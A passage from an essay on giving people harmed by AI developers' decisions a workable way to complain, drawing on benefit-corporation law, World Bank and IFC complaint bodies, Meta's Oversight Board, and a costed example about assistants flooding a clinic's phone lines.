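A duty to be fair to both patients makes more sense for whoever runs the calendar. If the clinic used a single agent to schedule everyone, it would already have a relationship with each patient and a record of each decision. Paliskara and colleagues found that single agents usually served the group better than teams of agents did, unless the teams had extra help such as clearer instructions. But a single agent would also see everyone's private information, and a patient it treated badly would have no assistant of her own to contest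 its decisions.

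## How could affected people be given a workable way to complain?

After an AI assistant moved her scan, the warehouse worker could complain to the app company and the developer, but neither would have to give her a decision. People whose interests a benefit corporation must weigh have a similar problem. Legal writers have proposed several ways for them to challenge a company. Bodies such as the World Bank's Inspection Panel have heard complaints from affected people for decades without involving a court.

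### Naming an outside enforcer

The model benefit corporation law already lets a company give outsiders the right to sue. *To “B” or not to “B”* (Burba, 2017), a law student's article, notes that many benefit corporations' charters contain no such right. No well-known company seems to have granted one, probably because the company would invite lawsuits and gain little. The version of the model law that Prince reprints omits this option, so a company would have to check its own state's statute.

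Burba wants each benefit corporation to choose one small outside group that has a special interest in its purpose and is clearly distinct from the general public. The group would appoint a director, who could bring a benefit enforcement proceeding. If the company later changed its purpose, it would pay the group an agreed sum. The group itself could sue only its own director, for neglecting her duties, so enforcement would depend heavily on her willingness to sue colleagues she meets every month. Everyone else would have to petition the state attorney general, who would act only in extreme cases.

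Naming an enforcer in the charter apparently wouldn't work for Anthropic or OpenAI, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with large enough stakes enforce the balancing duty. But Anthropic could get a similar result by giving a watchdog group the $2 million of stock it would need to sue. If the watchdog sued, it would still face Delaware's safe harbour. Its right as a shareholder to request the company's records might be more useful than its right to sue.

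### Oversight by attorneys general

Hacker (2016), in *“Profit, People, Planet” Perverted*, wants attorneys general to supervise benefit corporations much as they supervise charities. They would approve each company before it became a benefit corporation, receive its annual benefit report and sue if it abandoned its purpose. Hacker bases this proposal on Britain's regulator of community interest companies, which has strong powers but very little money.

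Some states have tried parts of this. Massachusetts and New Jersey make benefit corporations file their reports with the state, and New Jersey can revoke a company's status if it fails to file for two years in a row. Illinois treats the managers of another type of business, the low-profit limited liability company, as trustees of charitable assets, which brings them under charitable trust law. Hacker doubts this would work for benefit corporations, because a company could avoid it by promising to run its business responsibly instead of setting money aside for charity.

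Advance approval would catch some shams, but it wouldn't help much when a sincere company later changes. OpenAI would surely have passed such a test in 2015. Hacker also expects companies to find it harder to influence attorneys general than a separate commission. That looks optimistic now that AI industry money has gone into a Delaware attorney general election.

### Public benefit plans

Winston (2018), in *Benefit Corporations and the Separation of Benefit and Control*, argues that a company can't know whether it is helping people unless it asks them. Her example is TOMS, which became known for donating shoes to poor communities. After critics questioned the effects of its donations, the company began making some of its shoes in Haiti.

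Winston would require each benefit corporation to write a public benefit plan together with representatives of the people it means to help. Shareholders would have to approve the plan, which would last one or more years and set out specific steps or guidelines. A company without a current plan would lose its status as a benefit corporation.

She suggests three ways to enforce a plan. The representatives could walk away, which would force the company to find new partners before a deadline. They could sue to enforce the plan as a contract. Or the law could let them bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, limited to breaches of the plan. She would avoid large damages but might make the company pay the representatives' legal costs. The contract is the most promising option, because a judge can decide whether the company took a promised step and doesn't have to weigh everybody's interests. Walking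 away would do little to a company that no longer wanted a duty to balance interests.

No state seems to require such plans, but property developers sometimes sign similar contracts. In 2001 the developer of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center in Los Angeles promised a coalition of local groups parks, affordable housing and jobs for nearby residents. In return, the coalition supported the project. It had some leverage because the developer needed the city's approval. People living near a proposed data centre may be able to bargain the same way, but an AI developer can usually release a model without such approval.

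Winston borrows a test from the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser, under which an enforcer needs information, a right to challenge decisions and a reason to use that right. Winston thinks beneficiaries already have the information and the reason. This is plausible for a village that receives free shoes, but the warehouse worker doesn't know which model moved her scan. A right to complain would help her little unless somebody also had to tell her whom to complain about.

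### The case against wider standing

An AI developer's decisions can affect billions of people, and courts couldn't hear a suit from each of them. Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem with charities. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), New York's highest court let employees sue a foundation that existed partly to help them, because they belonged to a small, well-defined group with a special claim on its money. Burba borrows this test to choose her outside group.

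The test would work well for a data centre's neighbours but badly for translators, who live all over the world and may lose more. It would probably be better to let any affected group complain, but combine all complaints about one decision into a single case.

Nuisance suits would be less of a threat if an independent official screened complaints first. If a lawsuit costs $800,000 to defend, a company may pay up to that much to settle even a hopeless one. If the official can dismiss a bad complaint after the company has spent $5,000 answering it, the company would pay at most about $5,000 to settle. Ruling out damages would also remove the hope of a large payout.

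Burba would go further and require outsiders to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than plaintiffs normally have to meet. This seems a mistake, because outsiders have the least access to the company's records. Early screening can remove bad cases without making good ones harder to prove.

Organised groups may also use the right to complain for their own ends. Burba imagines a company that funds research on childhood illness and lets an autism charity sue it. The charity's chair wrongly believes that vaccines cause autism, and threatens to sue over every donation when the company decides to support a vaccine. A rival AI developer could cause similar trouble by quietly paying a watchdog's lawyers.

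Groups that complain on behalf of affected people could be required to name their funders and show written authority from some of those people. That wouldn't help people who have no organisation, so whoever hears the complaints could also investigate a small random sample of complaints from individuals.

A harder objection is that courts have no standard for balancing people's interests. They could avoid the problem by reviewing only how a decision was made, as they already do under the US National Environmental Policy Act. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and people whom a project would harm can sue if the study is inadequate. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the Act prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" agency action. Courts could similarly ask whether an AI developer had identified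 the people at risk, studied the likely harm and answered the main objections.

A developer could do all this and still go ahead with a harmful decision. But some harm happens because nobody thought about it, and a required study would sometimes prevent such harm. The study would also give journalists, regulators and employees something to cite.

The environmental law also provides the best evidence that review can make decision-makers too cautious. A White House council found that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Critics blame much of the delay on agencies' fear of being sued. If a similar delay held up an AI model that could detect cancers early, patients would die without ever knowing that they had a reason to complain. Short deadlines would reduce this danger. A release could also go ahead during a complaint unless the complainant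 showed a risk of serious and irreversible harm.

### Complaint bodies outside the courts

The World Bank, which lends mainly to governments, has a three-member Inspection Panel that since 1994 has heard complaints that the Bank harmed people by breaking its own policies. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has an ombudsman that investigates complaints and mediates disputes.

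Around fifty governments run national contact points, which hear complaints that companies have broken guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Meta's Oversight Board, created in 2020, reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

| Body | Who may complain | Complaints accepted | Remedies | Do findings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
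| Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project has harmed or may harm | Registered six of eight new ones in the year to June 2025 | Many findings have led managers to act | No |
| IFC ombudsman | Anyone whom a project affects or may affect | 46 open cases in the 2026 budget year | Many cases have led the IFC or its client to act | No |
| OECD contact points | Anyone with a legitimate interest, including unions and campaign groups | Probably more than half | Some remedy in 14 percent of campaign groups' cases by 2015 | No |
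| Meta's Oversight Board | Account holders, and Meta itself | Just over 50 decisions from about 400,000 appeals in 2023 | Usually overturns Meta in the cases it decides | Yes on the post, no on general policy |

The Inspection Panel's registration figures come from its *News & Visuals* page. A registered complaint leads to an investigation only if the Bank's Board approves one. In April 2026, according to the Panel, the Board approved an investigation of a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and accepted the Panel's advice not to investigate an emissions project in Indonesia.

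The best figures on remedies cover 16 complaint bodies at development banks. Accountability Counsel, a nonprofit that helps communities use these bodies, studied all 2,270 complaints filed with them through 2022 (Accountability Console, *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms*, 2025). Accountability Counsel's *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?* traces 1,897 closed complaints. The bodies found 710 of these eligible, and 495 reached an investigation report or an agreement. Of the closed complaints, 260 (14 percent) produced a commitment to act, and only 155 (8 percent) led to remedial action.

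Most complaints therefore failed at the first stage. Tsutsui (2024), in *Charting the path of every single complaint*, similarly found high barriers to entry but good odds for complaints that reached investigation or mediation. Many of the rejected complaints may have concerned matters outside the bodies' powers, while others may have failed because the rules were too hard to follow. The figures don't distinguish between these reasons.

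Many people never complain. They may not know that the World Bank is paying for the road through their village, and the borrower doesn't have to tell them that the Panel exists, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). The Panel has received only 186 complaints in more than thirty years, two law professors write in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). The Panel still fears a surge in complaints if it stops requiring people to approach the Bank's managers first. The task force disagrees, partly because the managers' grievance service already handles hundreds of complaints a year.

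### What happens when findings don't bind

Professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter report that the International Finance Corporation (IFC) ignored its ombudsman's finding against it over a coal-fired power plant in India. Fishermen and farmers near the plant sued the IFC in an American court. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the IFC didn't have the near-total immunity it claimed. But lower courts then dismissed the case because the main conduct at issue had taken place in India.

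The World Bank Group's complaint bodies partly make up for this lack of access to courts. The World Bank Group Task Force lists support for the institutions' legal immunities among the benefits of these bodies. An AI developer has no such immunity, so it shouldn't be able to make people give up their right to sue in order to use any complaint body it sets up.

A body without binding powers can still be useful. Accountability Console's *Beyond Remedies* (2026) describes cases in which such bodies helped to delay, suspend or end projects that threatened nearby communities. In the ombudsman's surveys, which cover 23 mediated cases, both community members and the companies they complained about rated the process and its outcome at roughly 7 to 8 out of 10. The companies would probably have given lower scores if they had thought most of the complaints were a nuisance.

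An Australian case is closer to an AI developer's position, because the company, the bank ANZ, had supplied someone else with the means to do harm. It had lent money to a sugar company that displaced hundreds of Cambodian families. Two campaign groups complained to Australia's OECD contact point in 2014, and in 2020 ANZ agreed to give the families its gross profit from the loan. Such results are rare, however. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, found that by 2015 only 1 percent of complaints from such groups had directly improved conditions for victims.

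A complaint body's independence is hard to protect, even after thirty years. In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards approved merging the Panel, the Bank's mediation service and the IFC's ombudsman into one body (World Bank, 2026). The new body will have a single leader and report to the boards instead of to management. Bradlow and Hunter had recommended keeping a three-member panel for investigations, arguing that three people can resist pressure better than one.

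Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) criticizes the boards for approving the merger before publishing the final report behind it or writing the new body's rules. Bank Information Center's *Statement on WBG Boards Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) accuses the boards of interference and cites the ombudsman's investigation of microfinance in Cambodia. If that accusation is right, an AI developer's complaint body should be independent of the directors whose decisions it reviews, as well as of managers.

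Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the Board's budget. But people without an account can't appeal to the Board, even about a post that discusses them. A similar rule at an AI developer would exclude most of the people discussed here.

### A complaint about automated phone calls

Suppose an AI developer releases a feature that lets its assistant phone businesses and keep calling until it gets an appointment. At a small clinic for farm workers with two receptionists, the share of callers who get through falls from 80 percent to 50 percent, because assistants working for other patients fill the lines. Most of the farm workers don't have an assistant. A local community group wants the developer to limit repeated calls to clinics.

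The developer has probably broken no law, and the patients would struggle to show the kind of injury that negligence law compensates. Whether the group gets a remedy depends on how the developer handles complaints.

| Design choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Users | Anyone affected, or a group with their written authority |
| About what | Breaches of the model specification | Any release decision that materially affects non-users |
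| Before whom | The developer's support staff | Three independent members |
| By what standard | The staff's own judgment | Whether the developer identified, studied and answered the likely harms |
| Access to records | None | The release review and call statistics, in confidence |
| Remedy | A reply | An order to reconsider, published reasons and repayment of modest costs |
| At whose expense | Each side pays its own | The developer pays, up to a limit |

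In the weak version, the group first has to find out whose assistant is calling. It then finds an online form that asks for a conversation number, which only a user would have. A volunteer persuades a friend with an account to submit the complaint. Eleven weeks later, support staff reply that the assistant was polite and honest on its calls and followed the specification. The group never finds out whether they passed the problem on to the engineers.

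The developer has spent perhaps $500, and the group has spent forty hours. If complaints like this succeeded as often as those made to development banks, about one in twelve would lead to remedial action. This one is probably less likely to succeed, because nobody outside the company has looked at it.

In the strong version, the assistant must say at the start of each call which company made it and where people can complain. The group files a complaint with written authority from forty patients. Within ten days, an official checks that the release could plausibly have caused the problem and that no similar case is under way. This costs $2,000.

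The two sides then have thirty days to reach an agreement with the help of a mediator, who costs $10,000. The developer offers to stop its assistants from calling this clinic. The group refuses because other clinics have the same problem and some patients with disabilities rely on an assistant to phone for them.

The three members now have sixty days to investigate, at a cost of $60,000. They read the developer's release review and find that staff had tested for fraud and harassment but never considered organisations with only a few phone lines. An engineer had suggested limiting repeat calls, but her manager rejected the idea because it would have cut successful bookings by 3 percent, and nobody had asked how the calls would affect other patients.

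The members order the developer to reconsider within thirty days and publish its reasons. They recommend a limit of one call an hour to any clinic, but they can't impose it. They also award the clinic $4,000 for extra receptionist hours. The developer settles on two calls an hour, and six months later the members check that callers are getting through again.

The process takes a little over four months. Adding $8,000 for the group's adviser and perhaps $40,000 of the developer's staff time to the $72,000 already mentioned brings the total to $120,000 before the award. For comparison, the IFC ombudsman has a budget of about $330,000 a year for each open case, and the African Development Bank's complaint body has less than $40,000. The World Bank Group Task Force warns that such averages hide large differences in the work involved.

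### Where the strong version could fail

The developer could reconsider, give sensible reasons and change nothing. The members could then publish their disagreement and send it to the company's mission guardian, if it has one. Giving the members power to impose the limit would help this clinic, but the members would be making product decisions about services they may not understand well. A reasonable compromise would let them impose temporary limits if patients were missing urgent care.

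The developer could also ignore an order. To prevent this, it could sign a contract with the complaint body stating that a main purpose of the contract is to benefit complainants and that they may enforce the body's orders. California courts would then have a much better reason to let complainants sue than they had in *Goonewardene*, where an employee couldn't enforce her employer's contract with a payroll company. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) would have little to fear from their shareholders for signing, since an informed and disinterested decision should fall within the safe harbour.

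A developer might not renew the contract after losing a few cases. A fund covering five years would at least keep the body running through one bad year. Each side could choose one panel member from a published list, and those two could choose the third, so the developer couldn't fill the panel with friends.

A remedy against one developer may not solve the clinic's problem either. If half the calls come from a competitor's assistant, the lines may stay busy. An app company could also switch to another model to avoid the limit. The IFC's ombudsman has a similar difficulty when the IFC has sold its stake in a company and lost most of its influence over it. A scheme covering all the large developers would work better, but it would probably take a law to make them join.

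The number of complaints could also become a problem, especially as AI assistants make them easy to write. If 10,000 people complained each year and 100 cases went through the full process, the cost would be about $32 million, or less than 0.1% of sales for a developer with $50 billion in annual sales. If there were 400,000 complaints, about the number of appeals Meta's Oversight Board received in 2023, screening alone would cost $800 million at $2,000 each. At that volume, the body would have to group similar complaints and screen most of them much more cheaply.

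The full process would also be excessive for the warehouse worker, who lost only $120. For losses that small, the body could pay a fixed sum on simple proof, such as a letter from the clinic, and keep a record of each claim. If two hundred people reported that the same assistant had moved their appointments, the members could then spend $120,000 investigating the cause.
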